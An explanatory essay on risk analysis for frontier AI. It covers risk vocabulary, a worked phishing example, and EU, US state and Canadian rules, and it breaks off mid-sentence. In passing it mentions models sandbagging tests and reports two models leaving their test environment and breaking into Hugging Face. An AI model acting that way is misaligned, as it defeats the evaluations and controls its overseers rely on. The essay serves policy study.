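# Risk analysis before AI development and deployment: what counts as sufficient

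## What is a risk analysis, and which AI decisions wait on it?

Risk analysis means estimating how likely an identified harm is and how severe it would be. Its methods come largely from industries in which one failure can kill many people. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace its numerical methods to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study split a reactor accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined these into a probability for the whole accident. Companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their day) now produce risk analyses too, partly by choice and partly because laws in Europe and some US states require it.

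The methods are harder to apply to AI models. A reactor's designers can list most of the ways it might fail, and they know where it will stand and who will run it. Nobody has such a list for a model that takes almost any request from almost anyone. People therefore still disagree about what an adequate analysis of an AI model would contain, and some of the disagreement comes from using the same words for different things.

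### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from two international documents. ISO 31000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is for any organisation managing any kind of risk. Guide 51, which ISO wrote with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is for people who draft safety standards for products. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the second edition of ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so an unexpected profit counts too. (A successor, ISO's *Risk management* (2026), was still a committee draft in January of that year.) ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the third edition of Guide 51, defines risk more narrowly as the probability of a harm together with its severity, and AI safety work mostly follows this definition.

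A hazard is a potential source of harm. If a chatbot can write fluent, personal emails in any language, fraudsters can use it to write phishing messages, which trick people into handing over money or passwords. The chatbot's skill is the hazard and the stolen money is the harm. A threat model describes who would do this, by what steps and with what result. Likelihood is the chance of the harm within a stated period; without a period, "likely" could mean this week or this century. ISO/IEC divide likelihood into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the dangerous event, and the chance of still avoiding or limiting the harm. For phishing, that means how many people get the message, how many act on it, and whether the bank can stop the transfer. Severity is the size of the harm.

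Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards are applied, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. Every product has some residual risk, so ISO/IEC discourage standard-writers from using the word "safe". The public takes the word to promise protection from all hazards, but it can mean at most protection from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm.

AI companies often use the term marginal risk for the risk a model adds to what exists without it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that developers measure it from different starting points, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. The choice matters because a series of modest increases, each measured against the previous model, can add up to a large one. If every release adds a fifth to the risk of the one before,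 four releases roughly double the risk.

### The order of work

Ziosi and colleagues adapt the sequence in ISO 31000 to frontier AI as five steps: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

In planning, the developer decides what is being examined, who will use it and how much risk would be acceptable. Guide 51 covers readily predictable misuse as well as intended use, so the fraudster belongs in the plan from the start. It helps to settle the criteria this early because a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to find whatever risk it has measured acceptable. The developer then lists the hazards and how each could lead to harm (identification), estimates the likelihood and severity of those harms (analysis), and compares the results with the criteria set during planning (evaluation). If the risk is too high, the developer mitigates it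 and repeats these steps, since a safeguard may not work or may create a new risk.

ISO/IEC also rank the mitigations. Designing out the hazard comes first, then guards and protective devices, and then information for the user, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. For a language model, rough equivalents would be leaving dangerous material out of the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and publishing a usage policy. Designing out the hazard can be difficult for a general-purpose product. In the phishing case, the model uses the same skill it needs to write any persuasive email, and a developer can hardly remove that skill without making the chatbot much less useful.

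Guide 51 includes the search for hazards in "risk analysis", while ISO 31000 treats it as a separate, earlier step. A company that promises a risk analysis may therefore be promising to look for hazards, or only to estimate the risks from hazards it already has in mind. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, separates the search for hazards from risk analysis, as ISO 31000 does.

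### One hazard in three forms

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes assessments that express risk in words (qualitative), on a scale (semi-quantitative) and in actual numbers (quantitative). The phishing chatbot can be assessed in all three ways.

An analysis can describe risk in words, for example, that fraudsters are very likely to use the model for phishing within the next year, with low harm to most victims and moderate harm in total. A manager can understand this quickly, but two experts may mean different things by "moderate", so NIST recommends defining each level with examples and noting the reason beside each rating. Ratings in words also make it hard to decide which hazards to tackle first when, say, ten are all rated "moderate".

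Using a scale, the same analyst might score likelihood 9 out of 10 and severity 3 out of 10, then multiply them to get 27 out of 100. This makes risks easier to rank, but the numbers mean nothing outside the exercise. A severity of 6 is worse than a severity of 3 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product doesn't measure the size of the risk. A rare attack with terrible consequences could score 3 for likelihood and 9 for severity, which also gives 27, but few people would want to treat the two risks alike.

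A quantitative analysis uses units that keep their meaning anywhere, such as dollars per year. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of cyberattack this way, one of them phishing by amateurs against targets with money or data worth stealing. In simplified form, their calculation is:

*expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

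In a hypothetical example, 1,000 attackers without AI each make 50 fraud attempts a year. If 1 percent of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $20,000, there are 500 frauds and $10 million in losses a year. With the chatbot, the number of attackers rises to 1,200, each makes 100 attempts, and 1.5 percent succeed, which raises the total to 1,800 frauds and $36 million. If the developer then bans suspicious accounts and this cuts attempts to 60 per attacker, losses fall to $21.6 million. That is the residual risk, and $11.6 million of it is marginal risk, meaning that it would not exist without the chatbot.

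Real data exist for some of these inputs. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites Anti-Phishing Working Group counts of 274,681 attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. A developer would need to know how much of this roughly fourfold rise AI caused, which the counts do not show.

Multiplying averages to get a single total is only correct if the factors are independent, and attackers who send more messages may send worse ones. The total also doesn't distinguish 500 frauds of $20,000 a year from a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster, since both average $10 million a year. Murray and colleagues give each factor a range and calculate a spread of outcomes, but they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

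The European Commission accepts all three forms. NIST suggests that a coarse rating in words may suit an early stage, when information is thin, and warns that numbers lose much of their rigour when they contain hidden subjective judgements. Murray and colleagues instead favour specific numbers, because these let experts find exactly where they disagree. That seems right so long as the developer publishes the inputs, since a total alone is no easier to check than the word "moderate". Some harms fit none of the forms well, and Ziosi and colleagues name discrimination and harms to human rights as examples. These harms are central for AI systems that screen job applicants or loan requests.

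### What a test of the model can show

Most of the data developers use in these analyses comes from tests of what a model can do. In the phishing formula, an experiment that measures how often volunteers click on emails written by the model informs only one factor, the chance of success. It doesn't measure how many people want to commit fraud or how much each victim loses. Jackson and colleagues therefore class capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks.

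Even the link to that one factor can be loose. Murray and colleagues relied on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither tests social engineering, which means manipulating people and is what phishing depends on. Their phishing estimates therefore assume that skill at breaking into software partly indicates skill at deceiving people, a limitation they acknowledge.

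The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a general "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour afterwards. Many benchmarks do not accurately measure the skill they are supposed to. Good scores also do not reliably predict performance in use. For example, across more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Models can also perform worse in tests than elsewhere, which is known as sandbagging. Testers can also under-test a model by allowing it fewer attempts or weaker tools than a determined user would.

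So a test can mislead in either direction. A high score exaggerates the risk if fraudsters are short of something else they need, such as bank accounts through which to move the money. A low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. But if a model really cannot perform a step that the harm requires, it adds little to that risk, whatever the attackers want. This is the sound part of the usual industry practice of adding safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, a limit stated as something the model can do. It depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform the step. Once a model passes the test, the score alone doesn't show how large the risk is or, as Murray and colleagues object, how much a safeguard has reduced it.

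### The decision points

A decision point is a moment when a developer must decide whether to proceed. Companies that sign the European Commission's chapter commit to go ahead with developing, marketing or using a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. A frontier model has at least five decision points in its life.

The earliest decision is whether to start training. No model exists yet to test, so the developer has to work from forecasts, earlier models and knowledge of the outside world. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that much of the work, including the choice of limits, can and should happen before the final training run. The next decision is whether to continue, which recurs because capabilities grow during training. Under the Commission's chapter, companies set trigger points in advance, such as a given amount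 of computing or a stage of development, at which they run lighter tests.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff begin to use the model, perhaps to write code or to help build and test other models. A company can easily start this without treating it as a decision. Staff often get the most advanced systems first, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release. The Commission's chapter requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, but staff may have been using it for a while by then.

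When a company releases a model through a service, customers use it over the internet while it stays on computers the company controls. The company can start with vetted users, monitor what they do, tighten its filters and withdraw the model if necessary. It can then decide separately on each expansion of access, with better evidence than it had for the previous one.

A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, cannot undo the release. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and train its safeguards away. In the phishing example, the developer can no longer ban accounts, so the yearly damage rises from $21.6 million back to $36 million. An analysis supporting release therefore has to assess the risk without the developer's safeguards and allow for tools that other people will later build around the model. Theft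 of the weights has much the same effect, which is why the Commission's chapter has companies protect the weights of their most capable models until they publish or delete them.

### Three questions inside "sufficient"

A critic who calls a risk analysis insufficient may be making any of three complaints, and each needs a different remedy.

One question is whether the analysis covers the right things. A careful study of phishing may leave out ransomware, or may examine a chatbot alone when customers will connect it to their email accounts. If safety means protection from recognised hazards, it depends heavily on who identifies them. No developer can prove that its list of hazards is complete, but it can show that the search was systematic and that outsiders took part. Campos and colleagues want open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangers without a fixed list of risks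 to check. They would let a developer drop a known risk only where scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply.

The figure of $21.6 million could be based on years of fraud records or on one employee's guess, and a reader couldn't tell which from the number alone. The reader also needs to know how far wrong the figure might be and whether an error of that size would change the decision. Under the Commission's chapter, companies state the foreseeable conditions in which their justification would no longer hold. A few developers have begun to set out such reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

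Acceptability concerns whether anyone should take the risk that the analysis has found, and more data will not settle this. ISO/IEC tie tolerable risk to "the current values of society". Campos and colleagues hold that regulators should in principle set the level through democratic processes, although at present companies set it implicitly through the safeguards they choose. If a broad and well-supported analysis finds a risk that nobody should accept, the analysis is sufficient, but the company should not release the model. Conversely, a company may be right that its model is harmless and still have published nothing that would persuade a sceptic.

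A safety margin, which is a gap between the estimated risk and the limit, can partly offset weak support. The Commission's chapter requires companies to set a margin that allows for tests that missed something, later gains in capability, and safeguards that users get around. A margin can't make up for poor coverage, because widening it around the phishing estimate doesn't protect anyone from a hazard that the analysts never listed.

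## What analysis do laws in force require?

Most of the binding rules on AI risk analysis are new, and some have not yet taken effect. As of December 2026, EU and California law require developers of frontier models to do a risk analysis. New York's law and part of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. For AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, the EU has postponed its main requirements to December 2027, while Canada has required its federal departments to complete an assessment since 2020. The rules differ widely in what the analysis must contain, how good it must be, and whether a bad result can stop development or deployment.

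### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The company that puts such a model on the EU market must test it, including by having people deliberately try to make it misbehave (adversarial testing). The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article gives no method for estimating a probability and sets no level of risk that would be too high.

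The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details for these models. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show in another way that it meets Article 55. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations outside Europe.

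A signatory must first identify risks, always including four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and write scenarios for each risk it identifies. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely in the EU market. The risk that a chatbot helps amateurs write phishing emails might therefore not count, since older models can write such emails too.

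For each risk on the list, the signatory gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident records, forecasts and expert interviews. It then tests the model, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates the harm's probability and severity.

The rules on testing are the most exacting. Under the European Commission's chapter, testers must try at least as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as the attackers in the company's own scenarios would, and must give the model the tools it is likely to have in real use. Both rules guard against low scores that result only from weak testing. Testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power, and enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed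 or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must treat the missing outside evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The chapter is much less detailed on modelling and estimation. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods, but they may express the result as a rating such as "moderate". The chapter defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond the practices that companies already accept. This standard works reasonably well for testing, where a regulator can compare companies' efforts, but less well for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI safety, and note that existing AI risk standards mostly address narrow systems, built for one kind of task. A company can comply fully by using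 the best available method and still have a poor estimate if that method is poor.

The chapter's recitals mention the precautionary principle for risks where the data don't yet allow a complete assessment. The only specific instruction attached to it is to consider trends in adoption and research when looking for risks.

### How a signatory decides

A signatory sets acceptance criteria before it makes the decision. For each of the four compulsory risks, it divides the possible levels of risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. The signatory may add estimates of the risk itself. It must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and give the assumptions behind the forecast.

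The company must estimate the probability of harm and take that estimate into account, but it can define its limit entirely in terms of capabilities, without stating a probability at which it would stop. It must also explain why staying within its tiers, with a safety margin, keeps each risk and the overall risk acceptable. The chapter therefore requires every signatory to set and defend a limit, but lets the signatory decide how high that limit is.

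If a risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the company must act before proceeding. It can hold the model back, restrict who may use it, or withdraw it. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The company then justifies its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In the report, the company argues that the risks are acceptable, describes how it reached the decision, and states whether outsiders influenced it. It includes the results of all relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each, so that officials can judge for themselves what a score means. It also compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers push the model as far as they can.

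The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The report is not due until the model goes on sale, and a company acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it first sends an interim version with the main justification. Officials may therefore receive the full evidence three weeks after the public has begun to use the model. The public receives only a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

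The company normally updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months. It must also update the report when something undermines the original argument, such as a serious incident, a new tool for the model, or a better test.

A company may do a lighter analysis of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher, within a negligible margin, and the company must foresee no new kind of scenario. The company may disregard minor gains in capability if they add no material risk. Comparing each model with the last could let small changes accumulate, so the drafters required the earlier model to have passed a full assessment itself, unless it was on the market before the chapter appeared.

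### What the AI Office can do about a poor analysis

The AI Office has been able to enforce these requirements only since 2 August 2026. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), Article 91 of the Act allows the Office to demand documents and information, Article 92 to evaluate a model, Article 93 to order corrective measures, and Article 101 to impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

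The Commission can also take a model off the market. In September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Officials can evaluate a model before its release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but the developer doesn't need their permission to release it. So in most cases, EU law would stop a badly analysed model after its release. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

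So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for companies with systemic-risk models. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are sensible questions about the quality of an analysis, and a good, current Model Report should already have answered them.

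It is less certain whether officials can check the answers. The new enforcement team has 38 people, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted 100 staff in the AI safety unit alone, and assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. On those numbers, the team has two to eight people per company at best. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

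In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and others point out that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, with officials who can directly measure things such as computing use and test results. That seems the right priority, because the power to order a better analysis is of little use if officials can't tell when an analysis is bad.

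### California, New York and Illinois

No US federal law requires an analysis of this kind. Three states require some analysis, and their laws share most of their text.

California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025, according to the US policy group Center Forward (2026), and has applied since 1 January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed a third law on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main duties, to publish a framework and undergo an audit, begin a year later. In December 2025 President Trump issued an order against state AI laws, which led several states to narrow or drop theirs. The order did not stop these three, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center.

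All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heavier duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

The laws require analysis only of "catastrophic risk". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison, finds the three definitions virtually identical. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

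- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

This definition puts a number on severity but not on likelihood. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a one-in-ten chance or a one-in-ten-thousand chance, so two developers could estimate the same probability for a risk and disagree about whether the law covers it.

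The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up over many incidents. If fraudsters used a chatbot to steal $2 billion in a year through 100,000 separate frauds, no single fraud would come near the limit. Deaths that occur one at a time are excluded for the same reason. The condition about supervision matters at least as much. A criminal who directs a model through each step of an attack on a hospital is supervising it, so on a plain reading the cyberattack clause doesn't apply, however many patients die. Under the EU's chapter, it makes no difference whether a person was in charge.

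The definition also has a marginal-risk rule, which lets a developer ignore harm from information that people can already find elsewhere. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, "elsewhere" means a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for broadly trained, general-purpose AI. A company therefore can't excuse its model because a competitor's model gives the same instructions. This baseline is stricter than the one some developers use, and it prevents companies from making one another's risks look normal.

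#### What developers publish

A large developer must write and publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews its assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Before or at release, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders took part.

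The framework the state laws require may look much like the one in the EU's chapter. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two sets of requirements. In its reading, the EU version must explain how the company will carry out every step from finding risks to securing the model. The state laws require only a description of the company's approach, so a company with a crude approach could comply by describing it accurately.

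A developer that breaks the framework it wrote and published is liable to a penalty. So is one that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. This gives the framework some force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little, because a vague commitment is hard to break. I see nothing in the Illinois Senate's text that would correct this, since it sets no minimum for how demanding a threshold must be.

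The states require more reporting on internal use than the EU does. The EU's Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. In the states, a large developer must also send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. These summaries can therefore cover models that are never released to the public. They are confidential, and the Illinois text exempts them from freedom of information requests.

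#### What the states can do

The state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation; in New York and Illinois it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens can't sue under the Illinois law. For a developer at the revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, compared with 3 percent or more in the EU.

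None of the three laws lets officials block a release because the analysis is poor or the risk is too high. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended Act follows California's disclosure approach. Illinois forbids large developers to build or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but that statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts and doesn't address risk.

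Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor sees unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result. It reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how well its internal controls work. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor could expose a developer that skipped tests it had promised, but would have less basis for objecting to tests that were too easy, because the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

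A defender of these laws would say they are meant to produce evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore leaves risk management to the companies, which have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose their evidence and gives government bodies a role in verifying it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues add that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

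I find this a persuasive reason to start with disclosure, because critics can examine even a weak analysis once it is published. But the argument depends on people verifying the analysis, which is hard to do from a summary that leaves out the inputs.

### AI used in decisions about people

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that employers, schools, lenders and public authorities use to make decisions about people. Article 9 applies to the company that builds the system, and Article 27 applies to some of the organisations that use it.

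Article 9 requires the builder to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The builder must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then estimate and evaluate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse. It updates this analysis with what it learns after sale. It must reduce risks in much the same order as Guide 51 recommends, starting with design and ending with information for users. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, must be acceptable. The builder must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it chose beforehand.

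For a tool that ranks job applicants, this could mean setting a maximum gap between the error rates for men and women before testing begins. The Act doesn't specify a figure. For most systems of this type, the builder also checks its own compliance, so it sets the limit, runs the test and decides whether the system has passed.

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people it may affect, what specific harms they could suffer, how humans will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. Article 27 does not cover an ordinary private employer that buys the applicant-ranking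 tool, so its applicants depend on the builder's Article 9 analysis, made by people who may not know which jobs the tool will be used for or who will apply.

Unlike Article 9, Article 27 has no test of acceptability. Under Article 27 alone, a city could record that a system will probably treat some residents unfairly, list a complaints procedure, notify the authorities and go ahead. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, might still prevent it.

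Neither article applies yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new starting date for systems of this kind as 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is 2 August 2028. The Commission originally tied the delay to the readiness of technical standards, which companies need in order to know what an adequate process looks like. The postponement doesn't affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

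The Commission is using some of the time to prepare a standard form for the rights assessment. Uuk reports that a draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027, and that organisations will have to use the final version and send the results to a national authority. A common form should make awkward questions harder to leave out, but it may also encourage people to fill in boxes without much thought. Some national authorities may have trouble reviewing the forms. Gao reports that by March 2026, months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their point of contact would be.

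### How Canada turns answers into a score

Canada's rule is narrower, but its method is unusually explicit. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a federal department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses an automated system to make or support an administrative decision about someone, and to publish the result. The directive does not cover private companies.

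The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions cover the project, the system and its algorithm, the type of decision, the effects on people, and the data. Each answer earns points, and answers that suggest greater risk earn more, such as an answer that the effects of a decision would be difficult to reverse. The points from the risk questions add up to the raw impact score. The mitigation questions cover whom the department has consulted and what it has done about data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. For these questions, a higher score is better.

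The two scores then combine in a simple way:

*If the department earns less than 80 percent of the possible mitigation points, final score = raw impact score.*

*If it earns 80 percent or more, final score = 0.85 × raw impact score.*

The final score, as a percentage of the highest possible raw score, determines the impact level. Level I covers scores up to 25 percent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75, and Level IV from 76 to 100.

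Suppose a department wants to automate decisions on a benefit, and the maximum risk score is 200 points. The system scores 114, or 57 percent, which puts it at Level III. The department has earned 75 percent of the mitigation points, too few to reduce the risk score. It then consults more widely and documents its checks on the data, which brings its mitigation score to 80 percent. The risk score falls by 15 percent to 96.9 points, or about 48 percent of the maximum, and the system moves to Level II.

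A human must make the final decision at Level III, whereas a Level II system can decide without direct human involvement. Higher levels also have stricter requirements for expert review and for explaining decisions, and a Level IV system needs the Treasury Board's approval before it can operate.

Five percentage points of mitigation therefore removed the human from the final decision, though a mitigation score of 79 percent would have brought no reduction. A perfect score brings the same reduction as 80 percent. Because the reduction is never more than 15 percent, it only changes the level of systems fairly close to a boundary. A system with a raw score of 90 percent falls to 76.5 and stays at Level IV whatever mitigation the department adds. This limit is a sensible safeguard because it stops departments from using mitigation to get a very dangerous system classified as harmless.

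As is usual with scales that add up points, a very bad answer on one question can be hidden by mild answers on the others. The points also record whether a department has taken a measure, which is easier to establish than whether the measure works. Still, anyone with the published answers can recalculate the score and dispute a particular answer.

### The laws compared

| Law and status in December 2026 | Required content | Required quality | If the analysis fails |
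|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55, with the Code; enforceable since August 2026 | Four named risks and a wider search; tests, scenarios, estimates, reasons for proceeding | State of the art, usually with outside testers | Orders to correct it; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal or recall |
| California SB 53; in force | Framework and summaries on catastrophic risk, including internal use | Mostly the company's own framework; no misleading statements | Up to $1 million per violation |
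| New York RAISE Act; from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois Act; from January 2027, framework and audits from 2028 | Much the same as California | As California, plus a yearly independent audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Article 9; from December 2027 | Risks to health, safety and rights, in use and foreseeable misuse | Tests against limits set in advance; acceptable remaining risk | Fines; withdrawal or recall |
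| EU Article 27; from December 2027 | People affected, possible harms, oversight, complaints | Official form; no test of acceptability | National authorities enforce it |
| Canada's assessment; in force | 106 questions on risk and mitigation | Fixed scoring; published answers | Pressure inside government; Level IV systems need approval |

The frontier laws are growing more alike in the documents they require companies to write, but much less so in what happens when a document is bad. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the three state laws together move US regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act.

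Suppose a developer's whole analysis of cyber risk is a page that rates it "low" because the model did poorly on one benchmark. In California, the developer would publish a summary, and it would probably have complied if it honestly believed the rating, had reasonable grounds for it and had not promised a better analysis in its framework. From 2028, an Illinois auditor might criticise the developer's internal controls, but would otherwise judge the developer against its own framework. In the EU, a developer relying on the Code would have fallen short because it used no scenarios, safety margin or outside testers and made no serious attempt to bring out the model's abilities. The AI Office could demand the missing work, test the model itself or, in an extreme case, order the model off the market.

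Suppose the developer does everything properly and finds a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Under the EU's chapter, it must decide whether that risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself, and persuade the AI Office that those criteria are reasonable. In the three states, it must disclose a summary and may then release the model. None of these laws sets a numerical limit that the developer, or the official reading its report, could use to judge whether 1 percent is too high.

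## How can acceptable risk be defined?

Regulators of older dangerous industries have set the numerical limits that the AI laws lack. An AI developer whose system had a 1 percent yearly chance of killing 1,000 people would far exceed them. British limits for transporting dangerous substances treat a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that size as unacceptable, and the developer's risk would be 100 times greater. The British figure comes from a survey used to compare industries in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Regulators in the survey differ widely, and the yearly probability they accept for 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

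### Limits in other industries

Under the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risks of accidental death and fatal cancer that people near a plant already face. Engineers find it hard to calculate cancer deaths for every possible accident, so they mostly work with two simpler measures. The first is core damage frequency, which is how often they expect a reactor to lose cooling and severely damage its fuel. Its benchmark is less than 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. The second is the frequency of a large release of radioactive material, with a benchmark of less than 1 in a million per year of operation.

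These figures are not licensing requirements. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the commissioners decided in 1990 that the estimates were too uncertain for that use. Staff use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough, and a plant gets its licence by meeting the regulations. The benchmark also applies to each reactor separately, so the total risk grows with the number of reactors. A fleet of 100 reactors exactly at the benchmark would average about one core damage accident a century.

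In aviation, the limit for a failure that would destroy an aircraft is one in a billion per flight hour. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains where the number came from. In the 1960s, British officials certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore allowed one accident per 10 million hours from system faults. Checking that total would have meant analysing every system together, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

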